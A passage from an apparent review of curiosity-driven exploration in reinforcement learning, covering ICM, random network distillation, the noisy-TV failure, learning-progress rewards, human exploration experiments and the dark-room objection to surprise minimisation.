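3. A *forward model* receives $\phi(s_t)$ and the action, and predicts the next features, $\hat\phi(s_{t+1})$.
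4. The forward model's squared error, scaled by a constant $\eta$, becomes the agent's reward:

$$r^i_t = \frac{\eta}{2}\left\| \hat\phi(s_{t+1}) - \phi(s_{t+1}) \right\|^2$$

Pathak and colleagues tested ICM on a nine-room map from the video game Doom, with a single reward for finding a vest. Starting 270 steps away, an ordinary agent never learned the task, but the same agent with ICM always did. From 350 steps away, the ICM agent succeeded in 66% of runs (probably two out of three, since the paper's graphs show three runs per method). Agents given random numbers as the reward never reached the vest.

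### Copying a random network

Random network distillation (RND) does not predict the future at all. Two networks read each observation. The target network $f$ has random weights that never change, and the predictor $\hat f$ learns to reproduce the target's output on whatever the agent sees. The reward is the remaining difference:

$$r^i_t = \left\| \hat f(s_{t+1}) - f(s_{t+1}) \right\|^2$$

The predictor copies the target's arbitrary outputs well only for observations like those it has trained on, so a large error indicates an unfamiliar observation.

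Burda and colleagues designed RND to handle noise. A model that predicts the result of a coin toss will keep making errors however many tosses it has seen. RND's predictor only has to learn the target network's outputs for heads and for tails, and both are fixed, so the coin soon stops producing a reward. In Montezuma's Revenge, agents trained only on the RND bonus, without the game's score, consistently found more than half of the first level's 24 rooms.

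### Why the reward for noise does not fade

Suppose the model predicts a number $x$ whose average is $\mu$ and whose variance is $\sigma^2$. If its prediction is $\hat x$, the expected squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(x - \hat x)^2\right] = (\mu - \hat x)^2 + \sigma^2$$

Training brings $\hat x$ closer to $\mu$, which shrinks the first term but cannot change the second. If the outcome is always the same, $\sigma^2$ is zero and the reward fades to zero. If a screen shows 0 or 1 at random, the best prediction is 0.5 and the error is 0.25 every time. An agent trained to maximise prediction error will therefore end up at the screen once everything else has become predictable.

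*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) reaches the same conclusion for a reward based on probability, $-\log p(\phi(s_{t+1}) \mid s_t, a_t)$. With a perfect model, the average reward equals the entropy of the outcome. A fair coin yields one bit per toss and a TV that switches uniformly at random among eight channels yields three bits per switch, so the agent prefers the TV.

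The distillation experiments include a clean test of this. Burda and colleagues changed only what the predictor had to predict. One version copied the target's output for the current observation (RND), and the other had to forecast the target's output for the next one. These are the final average scores on three Atari games with sparse reward:

| | Montezuma's Revenge | Private Eye | Venture |
|---|---|---|---|
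| No bonus | 2,497 | 105 | 0 |
| Forecasting error | 400 | 33 | 1,712 |
| RND | 8,152 | 8,666 | 1,859 |
| Average human | 4,753 | 69,571 | 1,188 |

In Venture, both bonuses helped greatly. In Montezuma's Revenge, the forecasting agent did worse than an agent with no curiosity because it spent its time stepping back and forth between two rooms. The game sometimes repeated the agent's previous action at random, a setting called sticky actions, so the agent could never predict whether one more step would take it through the doorway. This small amount of randomness in the controls caused the noisy-TV failure without a TV in the game.

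Any outcome that the agent's model can't learn to predict can trap a curiosity-driven agent, even if the outcome isn't random. *Curiosity and Procrastination in Reinforcement Learning* (Savinov and Lillicrap, 2018) describes ICM agents that were supposed to search a maze but kept firing a laser-like gadget at the walls. The marks it left followed the simulator's physics, which a better model could in principle have learned.

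### Why the TV needs a remote control

ICM ignores some kinds of noise. Static that appears on a screen whatever the agent does doesn't help the inverse model identify the agent's action, so the encoder can leave it out of the features, and the forward model then never has to predict it. Pathak and colleagues tested this by filling 40% of the agent's view with white noise. The ICM agent still solved the 270-step task perfectly, while a version that predicted pixels struggled, though it had managed the task without the noise. Because the noise was in view wherever the agent went, it could not attract the agent to any one place, but it made the pixel errors large everywhere, which hid the differences between familiar and unfamiliar rooms.

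If one of the agent's actions changes the channel, the inverse model has to detect that the picture changed in order to infer that the agent pressed the button. The encoder processes each image separately, so its features must differ from one picture to the next. The forward model then can't make the prediction it needs to make, which is which picture will come up.

In the large-scale study, Burda and colleagues tested this failure in a nine-room maze. The agent started in the room furthest from the goal and earned a point only for reaching it. Agents trained on that point alone never found the goal, while agents with a curiosity bonus usually learned to reach it every time. Adding a TV and an action for changing its channel slowed learning drastically, both with ICM's features and with random ones, though in some long runs the agent eventually reached the goal consistently. Savinov and Lillicrap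 write that a surprise-driven agent would stay in front of the TV forever, which is a stronger claim than the measured result.

It also matters how many different pictures the TV can show. Savinov and Lillicrap point out that with a limited number of channels, an agent soon has every show in memory, though it still can't predict which comes next. A reward for unfamiliar pictures then fades, but a reward for surprising changes does not. The table gives the behaviour to expect from each formula:

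| Reward | Static the agent can't affect | Remote control, few channels | Remote control, endless new pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count of whole images | Does not fade | Fades | Does not fade |
| Prediction error in pixels | Does not fade | Does not fade | Does not fade |
| ICM | Ignores it | Does not fade | Does not fade |
| RND | Fades slowly, if at all | Fades | Fades slowly, if at all |

The first row depends on what the agent counts. If it counts its own positions in the maze, a screen can't raise the bonus. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) makes the same distinction for RND by running one version on the agent's coordinates and another on the random pixels.

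### Traps for methods thought immune

Many researchers considered RND safe from the noisy-TV failure, since its target contains no randomness. Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues tested it with noise the agent could switch on in *How to Stay Curious while avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2022). In a grid world of four or six rooms, one otherwise useless action replaced about half of the next observation with random numbers. They counted how many distinct states each agent visited over five seeds. Agents rewarded for prediction error visited far fewer states when this action was available, and RND agents also explored poorly.

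RND fails here because new observations practically never run out. The predictor could in principle learn to copy the target on every pattern of noise, but until it does, each new pattern is unfamiliar and earns a reward. *Beyond Surprise* (2023) found a similar failure in a 3D maze where the agent carried the TV and could watch it at any time. RND gave its highest rewards for watching, and among the curiosity methods tested, only the paper's own modified version did better than an agent with no bonus.

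Mavor-Parker and colleagues then tested agents in Super Mario Bros. and Space Invaders, adding an action that replaced the next frame with random photographs. They trained the agents on intrinsic reward alone, so the game score could not draw them away from the photographs. RND and ICM-style agents fell into the trap. So did agents rewarded for *ensemble disagreement*, the spread among the predictions of several models, although they had coped with the noise in the grid world. In theory, the models should all learn to predict the average image, so their predictions should match. Mavor-Parker and colleagues suggest that this fails when the trap shows too many new images. In Mario, ensembles did considerably worse still when random pixels replaced the photographs.

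A trap also turned up in the Atari game Bank Heist, where nobody had planted one. In the game, a car drives through mazes robbing banks, which move to random places each time the car enters or leaves a maze. An ICM-style agent explored at first, then settled into driving in and out of mazes while dropping dynamite. It could predict neither where the banks would appear nor how the dynamite would explode. The large-scale study had reported no such behaviour in its games. Most of the other agents avoided this trap, although they did not explore particularly well.

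### Newer tests

Those results are several years old, and newer rewards resist noise in their designers' own tests. *Curiosity in Hindsight* (Jarrett, Tallec and colleagues, 2022) and *Temporal Representations for Exploration* (Mohamed, Ji and colleagues, 2026) both propose such rewards. The older rewards still fail, and *Beyond Noisy-TVs* calls robust exploration an open problem.

*CIG* (Joseph, Fechner and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the broadest comparisons. Every method used the same underlying agent and received no extrinsic reward, and the environments had added noise that depended on the agent's actions. On three grid-world tasks, RND, ICM and three other methods fell to almost no successes, while two methods based on ensemble disagreement kept succeeding. One of the methods that failed was APT, which rewards an agent for spreading its visits widely. Without noise, APT had achieved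 about twice as many successes on ObstructedMaze as the paper's own method, so its failure under noise can't reflect a general weakness at the task.

Their results with simulated robots are more mixed. In a maze for a four-legged robot, RND, ICM and APT all stalled near the start when there was noise. But RND and APT had also stalled without it, so noise can explain only ICM's failure. On a puzzle with nine buttons, RND kept most of its coverage despite the noise, and one combined method improved, which Joseph and colleagues can't explain. The noisy TV is a common failure of these rewards, but its severity varies a good deal with the task.

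Counting the states an agent visits can also make a distracted agent look like a good explorer. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) compared an RND agent with one that trains toward a given goal. The RND agent spent roughly two to four times as long in the room with the noisy TV, even after it had found the goal. Its success rate fell by only about 11%, compared with 8% for the other agent. It covered 91% of all states while the other covered 36%, because the noise created extra states to visit.

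### Why the failure comes sooner in a poor environment

Noise only wins once the alternatives have faded, so the amount there is to learn determines how long an agent stays useful. A simple calculation illustrates this. Suppose an environment has $N$ learnable states and one noisy screen. A learnable state yields a reward of $1/n$ on the $n$th visit, and the screen always yields 0.01. At first the screen is the worst choice available. After 100 visits to each learnable state, the two rewards are equal, and from then on the screen is the best choice. An agent that makes one visit per step reaches this point after

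$$t = 100\,N \text{ steps}$$

| Learnable states | Steps until noise is the best reward |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 100,000 |
| 10,000 | 1,000,000 |

These figures are illustrative. They assume that the agent visits all learnable states evenly, and that learning about one state does not improve its model of the others. They also assume a particular rate at which the reward fades. If the reward fell as $1/\sqrt{n}$, each state would need 10,000 visits, and every figure in the right-hand column would be 100 times larger. For RND, *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) notes that the rate is not well defined, because it depends on how the network learns. The figures also depend on the size of the noise. With a floor above 1, the screen would be the best choice from the first step.

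Under these assumptions, the delay grows in proportion to the number of learnable states, whatever the rate. The experiments above do not test this directly. Mavor-Parker and colleagues' grids come closest, but the four-room and six-room versions are too similar to reveal a proportional delay, and the same kinds of agent got trapped in both.

Without these assumptions, a poor environment mostly looks worse. Real networks generalise, so if 10,000 rooms repeat the same ten designs, a model that has learned one room of each design may predict the rest. The agent would then run out of things to learn after about 1,000 steps instead of a million. The agent also can't learn from states it can't reach. In the first level of Super Mario Bros., Pathak and colleagues' curious agent got stuck 38% of the way through, at a pit that takes a specific sequence of 15 to 20 key presses to cross, so it never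 reached the rest of the level.

Rare extrinsic reward removes the other thing that could draw an agent away from the screen. With a discount factor of 0.99, earning 0.01 at every step forever is worth

$$\frac{0.01}{1 - 0.99} = 1$$

while a single point 350 steps away is worth $0.99^{350}$, or about 0.03. If the agent adds the two kinds of reward with equal weight, the screen is worth over 30 times as much as the goal, even to an agent that knows exactly where the goal is. The goal would win only if the designer set the bonus's weight $\beta$ below about 0.03.

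By contrast, a player who makes progress in a commercial video game keeps seeing new things. In the large-scale study, Burda and colleagues trained agents on 48 Atari games without showing them the score, and ICM-style agents scored higher than random play in 75% of the games. They suggest that game designers lay out levels so that novelty leads players forward. Good results on such games are therefore weak evidence of how the same reward will work in a bare or repetitive environment.

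### Danger, toys and running out of reward

Agents can also fixate on things that are rare but not random. Once RND agents in Montezuma's Revenge had collected all the points they could reliably get, they often began playing with hazards, such as by jumping back and forth over a moving skull, moving in between laser gates, and getting on and off disappearing bridges. Burda and colleagues suggest that dangerous states are hard to reach and so stay rare in the agent's experience, which keeps the reward for reaching them high. A bonus based on visit counts should have the same effect, since it also depends on rarity.

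In the large-scale study, agents learned to avoid dying because it sent them back to the beginning of the game, which they already knew well. They received no signal that a game had ended, so death was only a change of scene. Such an agent has no general aversion to harm and might well seek out death if it led somewhere new.

Rewards that do not measure surprise can also trap an agent. Belikov describes an agent rewarded for empowerment that keeps flipping a switch with many settings, because the switch lets it reach many states and control which one comes next. This agent would get stuck on a good toy rather than a noisy TV. A reward for information about the current state of the world has a similar flaw, since each throw of a die provides $\ln 6$, or about 1.8, nats of information. Belikov doubts that a change to the agent can solve this and proposes giving agents a limited supply of energy,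 so that they have to leave the toy to find food.

If the environment contains neither noise nor toys, a fading curiosity reward may leave the agent with no reason to act. Pathak and colleagues saw this in Mario when they trained an agent on the first level using curiosity alone, then moved it to other levels. On the third level it covered a distance of about 319 without further training, but only 98 after 1.5 million more steps of curiosity-only training on that level. The agent could not get past a difficult point and had already learned everything before it, so it had almost no reward left to learn from and its policy gradually degraded. On the second level, where it could keep making progress, the same amount of extra training raised the distance from 32 to 466.

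Pathak and colleagues compare this to boredom, but it is closer to apathy under the definitions Meagher and Mason used for mink, because the agent did less and did not turn to other stimulation. Counts and RND have the same weakness because their rewards also fade. Filtering out noise does not remove this weakness. In Bank Heist, Mavor-Parker and colleagues' noise-resistant agent explored well in four of five runs but stopped exploring in the fifth.

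## Rewards for learning progress, tested on agents and on people

An agent rewarded for prediction error stays at a noisy TV because its error there stays high. If it were rewarded for reducing its error instead, it would soon earn no reward there. Researchers call the rate at which an agent's predictions improve its *learning progress*. An agent can make fast progress even when its error is small.

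### Rewarding the fall in error

The simplest progress reward compares the model's error on an observation before and after it trains on that observation:

$$r^i_t = e_{\text{before}} - e_{\text{after}}$$

Here $e$ is the size of the error. If training cuts the error at a fork from 0.8 to 0.5, the agent gets a reward of 0.3. Once the model predicts that fork perfectly, the agent gets no more reward there.

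The agent still gets a little reward from noise under this formula. Suppose a screen shows 0 or 1 at random and the model predicts 0.5. The screen shows 1, and training moves the prediction a tenth of the way toward 1, to 0.55. The error on that observation falls from 0.5 to 0.45, so the agent gets a reward of 0.05, although the model is no better at predicting the next observation. The agent can collect about this much at every step for as long as the model keeps adjusting.

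Schmidhuber's 1991 design is less prone to this because a second network learns the usual size of the model's error in each situation. The reward is the change in that network's estimate, and it can be negative. At the screen, the estimate drifts up and down around one level, so the rewards roughly cancel out. Schmidhuber also wanted agents to learn easy things before hard ones. An agent that seeks progress starts with what it can learn quickly, instead of going to whatever its model predicts worst, as an agent that seeks errors does.

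In *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, which appeared at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026, Hou, An and Du apply the idea to agents that see images. Their method, Learning Progress Monitoring (LPM), works as follows:

1. A model predicts the next observation from the current one and the agent's action.
2. The agent computes the logarithm of the mean squared error, averaged over all pixels.
3. A second network, the error model $g$, estimates what this logarithm would have been before the model's latest update.
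4. The difference is the reward:

$$r^i_t = g(o_t, a_t) - \log \mathrm{MSE}_t$$

If the squared error was 0.2 before the update and is 0.1 now, the reward is $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. A fall from 0.002 to 0.001 gives the same reward, so the reward depends on proportional improvement. At the random screen, the error model learns the usual level of the error, and the reward averages zero.

### Other ways to discount noise

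Some methods try to work out how much of an error is noise without waiting to see whether it falls. The noise-resistant agent that Mavor-Parker and colleagues tested in Bank Heist has a model that predicts the next observation and also the variance $\Sigma$ to expect around it. Its reward is

$$r^i_t = \left\| s_{t+1} - f(s_t, a_t) \right\|^2 - \lambda\, \Sigma(s_t, a_t)$$

With $\lambda$ set to 1, a well-trained model's average squared error on the random screen is 0.25 and its predicted variance is also 0.25, so the reward averages zero. The screen can still attract the agent until the model has learned the variance. Ensemble disagreement needs no estimate of the noise, because the models' predictions should converge even for a random screen.

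The most direct measure of learning is *information gain*:

$$\mathrm{IG} = \mathrm{KL}\big(p(\theta \mid D)\,\|\,p(\theta)\big)$$

This is the distance between the probabilities the agent assigns to different model weights $\theta$ before and after it sees the data $D$. Once an agent knows that a coin is fair, further tosses hardly change these probabilities, even though each toss remains unpredictable. But tracking probabilities over all the weights of a large network takes a lot of computation.

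Hou and colleagues call their easier-to-compute reward a monotone indicator of information gain, but their theorem proves only that the reward is at least as large as the information gain divided by a constant. A reward of zero therefore means no gain, but a large reward may overstate what the agent has learned. The proof also assumes equal noise everywhere, while a noisy TV is noisier than the rest of the environment. Given these limits, the case for LPM depends mainly on its experiments.

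One of these used the Mountain Car problem with an extra control that froze the car and returned random observations. With five seeds per method, *Beyond Noisy-TVs* gives the share of the car's possible states that each agent visited:

| Reward | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Learning progress (LPM) | 76.5% | 67.0% |
| Ensemble disagreement | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| RND | 45.5% | 28.0% |
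| Error minus expected variance | 33.0% | 13.2% |
| Prediction error in ICM's features | 90.9% | 12.8% |

Noise reduced LPM's exploration the least, but without noise LPM explored less than ensemble disagreement or ICM. Its lead over ensemble disagreement in the noisy version is uncertain, because LPM's coverage had a standard deviation of 14.6 percentage points across runs. In a 3D maze with 2,176 places to visit, LPM explored the most under both kinds of noise tested. Without noise, a method based on distance from earlier observations explored slightly more.

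### A grid that is half noise

Bhaskara and Wang, in *Curiosity-Critic*, start from a broader aim. They want to reward the fall in error over every transition the agent has ever visited, since training on a new place can spoil predictions about old ones. Computing this at each step would mean rerunning the model on its whole history. But if we add up the rewards over all of training, without discounting, most of the terms cancel. Each visit contributes the error at the time minus the error that will remain on that transition when training ends. The agent can't know the final error in advance, so a network called a critic estimates it (unlike DDPG's critic, it does not estimate action values):

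$$r^i_t = e_{\text{before}} - \phi(s_t, a_t)$$

The critic $\phi$ learns from the error left after each training step. Learning how hard something is to predict should be easier than learning to predict it, so the critic can identify noise long before the main model is accurate.

The test world is a 30 by 30 grid. In one half, each of the 450 cells always shows the same pattern of 200 black or white pixels. In the other half, every visit brings up a new random pattern. Agents start on the noisy side of the boundary and move for 35,000 steps. The score is the model's error on the 450 learnable cells. For each cell, Bhaskara and Wang take the square root of the summed squared differences between the predicted and true pixels, then average over the cells. A model that answered 0.5 for every pixel would score

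$$\sqrt{200 \times 0.5^2} \approx 7.07$$

These are the final errors, averaged over five seeds:

| Method | Final error on learnable cells |
|---|---|
| Prediction error | 7.11 |
| RND on pixels | 6.84 |
| Visit counts | 5.59 |
| Fall in error after one training step | 2.94 |
| Random movement | 2.35 |
| RND on the agent's position | 2.22 |
| Curiosity-Critic, with a lookup table as critic | 1.91 |
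| Curiosity-Critic, with a neural network as critic | 1.86 |
| Curiosity-Critic, given the true noise level | 1.74 |

The agent that sought prediction error left the learnable half within a few thousand steps, and its model ended up predicting no better than a constant guess. The agent with the neural critic spent 71% of its last 5,000 steps on learnable cells, compared with 43% for random movement. Its critic's estimate was within 5% of the true noise level by step 400.

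The simplest progress reward, the fall in error after one training step, did worse than moving at random. Bhaskara and Wang attribute this to measuring progress from one observation, which is unreliable. The small reward that noise earns under that formula may also have contributed. Random movement is a strong baseline because the grid has no walls and a wandering agent soon reaches the learnable half. Something besides noise probably held back the agent rewarded by visit counts, since an agent that spread its visits evenly would have spent half its time on learnable cells and should have done about as well as random movement. The comparison also leaves out ensemble methods and LPM, so it doesn't establish which noise-resistant reward is best.

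### Twenty-four rewards without a noisy TV

Noise resistance matters less if the environment is mostly learnable. In *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation*, Keller, Kutscher and colleagues (2026) compared 24 intrinsic rewards using DreamerV3, which learns a model of its environment and trains policies on sequences the model generates. Nine of the rewards favour curiosity (measured by prediction error, uncertainty or progress), four favour rarely visited states, and eleven favour control over what happens, including empowerment. After the agents had explored on intrinsic reward alone, Keller and colleagues tested how useful each agent's model was for set tasks.

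Curiosity rewards were the strongest family overall, but no single reward was best on every task. On 25 tasks with simulated bodies, many of the agents matched one trained on the task itself. In Craftax, a game of gathering materials and making tools, the best agent reached 51% of the task-trained agent's score before any practice at the game, and plain prediction error did well as a reward. After 500,000 steps of practice, the leading agent, trained with a reward called Never Give Up, scored 15.8, compared with 5.9 for an agent that started from scratch. Never Give Up multiplies RND's bonus by a measure of how new a state is within the current episode.

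Elaborate rewards often did no better than simple ones. Averaged over nine settings, exploring with plain ensemble disagreement raised later scores by 19.8% of a task-trained agent's score, compared with 10.7% for CIG, a more complex related method. The study included one progress reward, which compares the model's error with that of a slowly updated copy, but Keller and colleagues do not name it among the best performers. None of the environments had an added noisy TV, so the study provides little evidence about noise resistance. The results suggest that prediction error is a good guide for exploration when most errors are about things the agent can learn.

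### When nothing is left to learn

A progress reward falls to zero on noise and on anything the agent has mastered. In a poor environment, everything soon falls into one of these two categories. Suppose each fork in a ten-fork maze starts with an error of 1, and training on one fork does not affect the others. Under the simplest formula, the reward is the drop in error from each training step, so the rewards at a fork add up to its first error minus its last. The whole maze therefore contains 10 points of intrinsic reward, however long the agent stays.

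After that, the agent's behaviour depends on the rest of its objective. If it has found the exit, only the extrinsic reward remains, and it can collect that as the designer intended. If it hasn't, it expects no reward from any action, and its policy has nothing to learn from. An agent whose algorithm also rewards varied actions will keep wandering and may find the exit by luck.

A penalty for moving can stop the agent before it has finished learning. Suppose each visit to a fork carries a penalty of 0.1 and halves the error there. Successive visits earn rewards of 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.0625, so the fourth reward is smaller than the penalty. An agent that weighs only these two amounts will stop after three visits, leaving an error of 0.125 that it could still have reduced. The agent becomes passive even though its intrinsic reward works as designed.

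Zero progress also means only that the agent has nothing left to learn in the places it reaches. In Montezuma's Revenge, LPM's reward declined as the agent got used to the rooms it knew, then rose sharply again when the agent entered a new area after about 20 million steps.

An agent that has learned everything in its environment faces a different problem when the environment changes. If a jammed door starts to open, the model's predictions suddenly get worse, and a reward that can go negative will at first punish the agent for trying the door. Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi (2024), in *Why learning progress needs absolute values*, argue for rewarding the size of the change whether predictions get better or worse. The door would then attract the agent immediately, but the noisy TV could attract it again too, because gains and losses in prediction accuracy that used to cancel out would all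 count as positive. One of Schmidhuber's 1991 variants avoided this problem. A network first learned the average change in the model's predictions for each situation, and the reward was the absolute value of that average, which stays near zero for noise.

Intrinsic reward can also run out while an agent still has plenty to learn. Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) found this in *What You Think Is What You See* while developing GLANCE, a training method for agents that use a vision-language model (one that processes both images and text). Before acting, the agent writes down what it expects to see. A small network called a projector translates the model's internal state at the end of that prediction into visual features. The agent is rewarded for the difference between these features and those of the actual next image.

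This rewards error rather than progress, but the reward fades in the same way when the error does. The projector quickly learned to match superficial features, so the error vanished before the part of the model that processes images had adapted. Li and colleagues call the result *curiosity drain*, in which the agent stops exploring as though it had mastered its environment. When the error has barely changed for a set number of steps, their remedy gives the projector new random weights and leaves the image-processing part unchanged. The error then jumps, giving the agent a reason to revisit familiar states.

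The error followed a sawtooth pattern over training, and the agent's success rate rose after each jump. In a box-pushing puzzle and a navigation task, agents without these resets learned well at first but ended up performing worse than agents with them. When task reward was sparse, the full GLANCE method raised success at the puzzle from 61% to 74%, though that gain reflects everything GLANCE adds, not only the resets.

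Renewed exploration could plausibly explain the gain, but the same error also trains the image-processing part, so a reset may have helped by improving the agent's vision. Counting the new states that agents visited after each reset would help to distinguish these explanations. If an agent has mastered its environment, a reset will only make it revisit familiar states.

### People in front of a noisy TV

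Researchers have often assumed that people are not distracted by noisy TVs. Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*. Participants moved between 61 states, each shown as a picture on a screen, by clicking one of three disks. Six pictures formed a path to the goals. Wrong clicks led to two trap pictures, whose only exit was back to the start of the path. At the fourth picture on the path, one disk led to a region of 50 other pictures that served as the noisy TV. In this region, two disks led to another of the 50 pictures at random, and the third always led back to the path.

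Participants had to reach a goal five times, and they knew that there were three goals, worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs. The researchers made two of the goals so hard to find that they could expect everyone to find the same one, but they varied its value from person to person. Of the 57 people analysed (63 took part), 21 had a goal worth 2 francs, 19 had one worth 3, and 17 had one worth 4. After the first success, the 2-franc group could hope to gain the most by searching further, while the 4-franc group could gain nothing.

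Participants whose goal was worth less searched longer in the remaining four rounds and spent a larger share of that time in the random region. The 2-franc group's searches did not get shorter from the second round to the fifth. The data favoured no trend over a trend by a factor of 3.7, which is moderate evidence from a small group. Some people in the 4-franc group also kept visiting the random region, even though they had already found the best goal.

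Afterwards, 30 of the 57 people could reconstruct the whole path from the traps to the last picture before the goal, so they were not simply lost. Modirshanechi and colleagues accept that the 2-franc group had good reason to keep searching, since better goals existed, but argue that people spent too much of the search in the random region. An ideal agent that sought information gain would have visited that region less and less as it learned how the region behaved.

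The researchers fitted four learning algorithms to the participants' choices to find out which signal people were following. Three used intrinsic rewards: one for novelty (rarely seen pictures), one for surprise (unexpected transitions), and one for information gain. The fourth had no intrinsic reward but started with high estimates of every action's value. The novelty algorithm fitted most participants' choices best, and information gain came second. The novelty algorithm predicted more than 40% of individual clicks in the first round and more than 60% in the fifth, compared with 33% for guessing.

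A region with only 50 pictures might be expected to lose its novelty. That depends on the definition, which the same group set out in an earlier study. Xu, Modirshanechi and colleagues (2021), in *Novelty is not surprise*, define the novelty of a state as

$$N(s) = -\log \frac{C_s + 1}{t + n}$$

where $C_s$ is the number of visits to the state so far, $t$ is the total number of steps, and $n$ is the number of states. This measures how rare a state is compared with the others. If someone spends half their time spread evenly over 50 pictures, each takes up about 1% of the steps and has a novelty of about 4.6, after 1,000 steps or after 100,000. A picture that takes up 10% of the steps scores 2.3. The count bonuses used for artificial agents, such as $1/n(s)$, would fade in the same region.

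In the 2021 study, 12 people explored 11 states with no randomness, and novelty again explained their choices better than surprise or uncertainty. Seeking novelty helped them because the rarest pictures were nearest the goal. They reached the goal in 118 clicks on average, while random clicking would have taken about 10,000. In the later study, the random region made seeking novelty a disadvantage.

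The models have around 30 adjustable parameters, and Modirshanechi and colleagues claim only that the novelty model summarizes the choices well, not that it describes how people decide. Participants paid no money to explore, so a charge per click might have shortened their searches.

### People who follow their own progress

An experiment with a different task found that people do track how fast they are learning. In *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration*, Ten, Kaushik and colleagues (2021) had 382 people play an online game with four families of monsters. On each turn, a player saw a monster from one family, guessed which of two foods it liked, and immediately learned whether the guess was right. In the easiest family, one visible feature determined the answer. The second added an irrelevant feature, and the third required players to combine two features. In the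 fourth, the answers were random. After 15 compulsory turns with each family, players had 250 turns in which they could choose any family.

Ten and colleagues fitted models to these choices using each player's recent success rate with each family and the change in that rate, their measure of learning progress. The models that included progress fitted best. People use progress to avoid the random family, where their success rate stays near 50%, and use the success rate itself to identify families that are too easy.

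However, progress did not guide people strongly enough to keep them away from noise. Ten and colleagues told 196 of the players to learn as much as they could for a test. This group spent 37% of its turns on the random family, more than on any other. The 186 players without a learning goal spent 23% there and favoured the easiest family. Players who were trying to learn seem to have sought out difficulty, and the random family always looked the most difficult. The group with the learning goal still learned more overall, with 88 players mastering all three learnable families, compared with 52 in the other group.

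The two experiments therefore disagree less about behaviour than about the signal behind it, and their tasks differ in ways that could explain this:

| | Modirshanechi and colleagues | Ten and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What people chose | The next step on a long route | One of four activities |
| Feedback on learning | None | Right or wrong after every guess |
| Reason to continue | Hidden goals worth more money | A test, or no set goal |
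| Differences in novelty | Large | Small after the compulsory turns |
| Signals in the models | Novelty, surprise, information gain | Success rate, learning progress |

People can follow their progress only if they can see it, and the monster game showed it on every turn. In the picture environment, participants would have had to judge for themselves how well they understood the random region. Novelty was easy to notice in the picture environment, but in the monster game it could hardly guide a choice among four families that the player had already met equally often. Modirshanechi and colleagues group learning progress with information gain and expect their result to apply to both, but they did not fit a model that tracked success at a task.

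People seem to use both learning progress and novelty when a task lets them. In *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration*, Poli, Meyer and colleagues let participants move freely between environments with learnable but noisy sequences of events. People stayed longer where they were making more progress. When they left, they chose their next environment by how much progress they expected to make there and by how new it looked. *Exploration in 4‐year‐old children is guided by learning progress and novelty* (Poli, Meyer and colleagues, 2024) found both preferences in 102 four-year-olds playing a hiding game on a touchscreen. Children who were more interested in making progress also tended to learn the game better.

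## Agents that avoid surprise, and the dark-room problem

Curiosity and progress rewards send an agent toward things it cannot yet predict. An agent can instead earn reward by keeping to what it already expects. Some neuroscientists believe all living things work this way, which would make it puzzling that animals explore at all. Machine-learning researchers have built agents with this motive and tested them in both calm and disruptive environments.

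### Why a constant room is ideal

*Surprise* here is a number, computed from the probability $p(o)$ that the agent gave to an observation $o$ beforehand:

$$S(o) = -\log p(o)$$

Some curiosity rewards also use surprise, but a surprise-avoiding agent tries to keep it low. Surprise is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2, and an observation that was certain to occur has zero surprise.

Suppose an agent in a dark, silent room initially thinks the next moment is equally likely to be dark or light, and updates that estimate as it observes the room. After $n$ dark moments, a simple estimate of the probability of darkness is $(n+1)/(n+2)$. The surprise of the next dark moment is 1 bit at the start, 0.14 bits after nine dark moments and 0.014 bits after 99. It keeps falling toward zero, which is the lowest surprise possible anywhere, so an agent whose only goal is to avoid surprise should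 stay in the room.

This is the *dark-room problem*, an objection to two related theories of the brain. The free-energy principle, developed mainly by the neuroscientist Karl Friston, holds that organisms minimise free energy, a quantity that is never smaller than surprise but easier to compute. Predictive processing holds that the mind's basic aim is to reduce its prediction errors. Yet people do not seek out dark rooms, and Hebb's isolated volunteers asked to hear an old stock-market report.

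### Surprise depends on what the agent expects

*Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) presents the issue as a conversation. Thornton, an information theorist, poses a dilemma. If the agent's probabilities are just the frequencies of its raw sensations, it should go to the dullest place available and never move. If the agent may interpret its sensations in any way, the theory fits every behaviour and seems true by definition.

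Friston answers that surprise exists only relative to a model, meaning everything about an organism that embodies expectations, including its body. We can write the two quantities he distinguishes as

$$H(s) = -\sum_s p(s)\log p(s), \qquad H(s \mid m) = -\sum_s p(s)\log p(s \mid m)$$

where $p(s)$ is how often a sensation $s$ occurs and $p(s \mid m)$ is how likely the model $m$ makes it. A dark room minimises $H(s)$, but organisms minimise $H(s \mid m)$. Suppose an animal's model gives darkness a probability of 1% and divides the rest equally among 50 daylight scenes. Each moment in the dark then costs 6.6 bits, while daylight costs 5.7, so the animal should leave. Cave-dwelling species have different models and can stay.

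The answer works, but it depends on the details of the model. If the animal divided the same 99% among 200 daylight scenes, each would carry 7.7 bits of surprise, and the dark room would again be less surprising. The animal's expectations also have to stay fixed, because if it kept learning from the dark room, darkness would soon stop being surprising. And with 50 scenes, staring at one forever produces the same 5.7 bits of surprise per scene as seeing them all. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* distinguishes avoiding empty places from exploring new ones, since explaining why animals do the first does not explain why they do the second. Friston's fuller answer is that animals evolved in a changing world, so their models include the expectation that they will move about.

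Thornton replies by imagining robots with cameras at a football ground. All reduce surprise, but each assigns probabilities differently. One expects blobs of colour, so when it sees a pink blob it does nothing. Another expects a chequered texture and wanders until it finds a tartan flag in a back room. A third understands football, recognises the pink blob as an elephant on the pitch, and flees. Friston argues that evolution, or a designer, would select the robot with the lowest average surprise. Clark, a philosopher, doubts that this accounts for every important feature of a mind.

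Friston's reply shows that a surprise-minimising animal need not choose the dark room. However, the explanation now depends mostly on where the animal's expectations came from. A newly built program has no evolutionary history, so its designer would have to supply its expectations.

### Hunger, optimism and the long run

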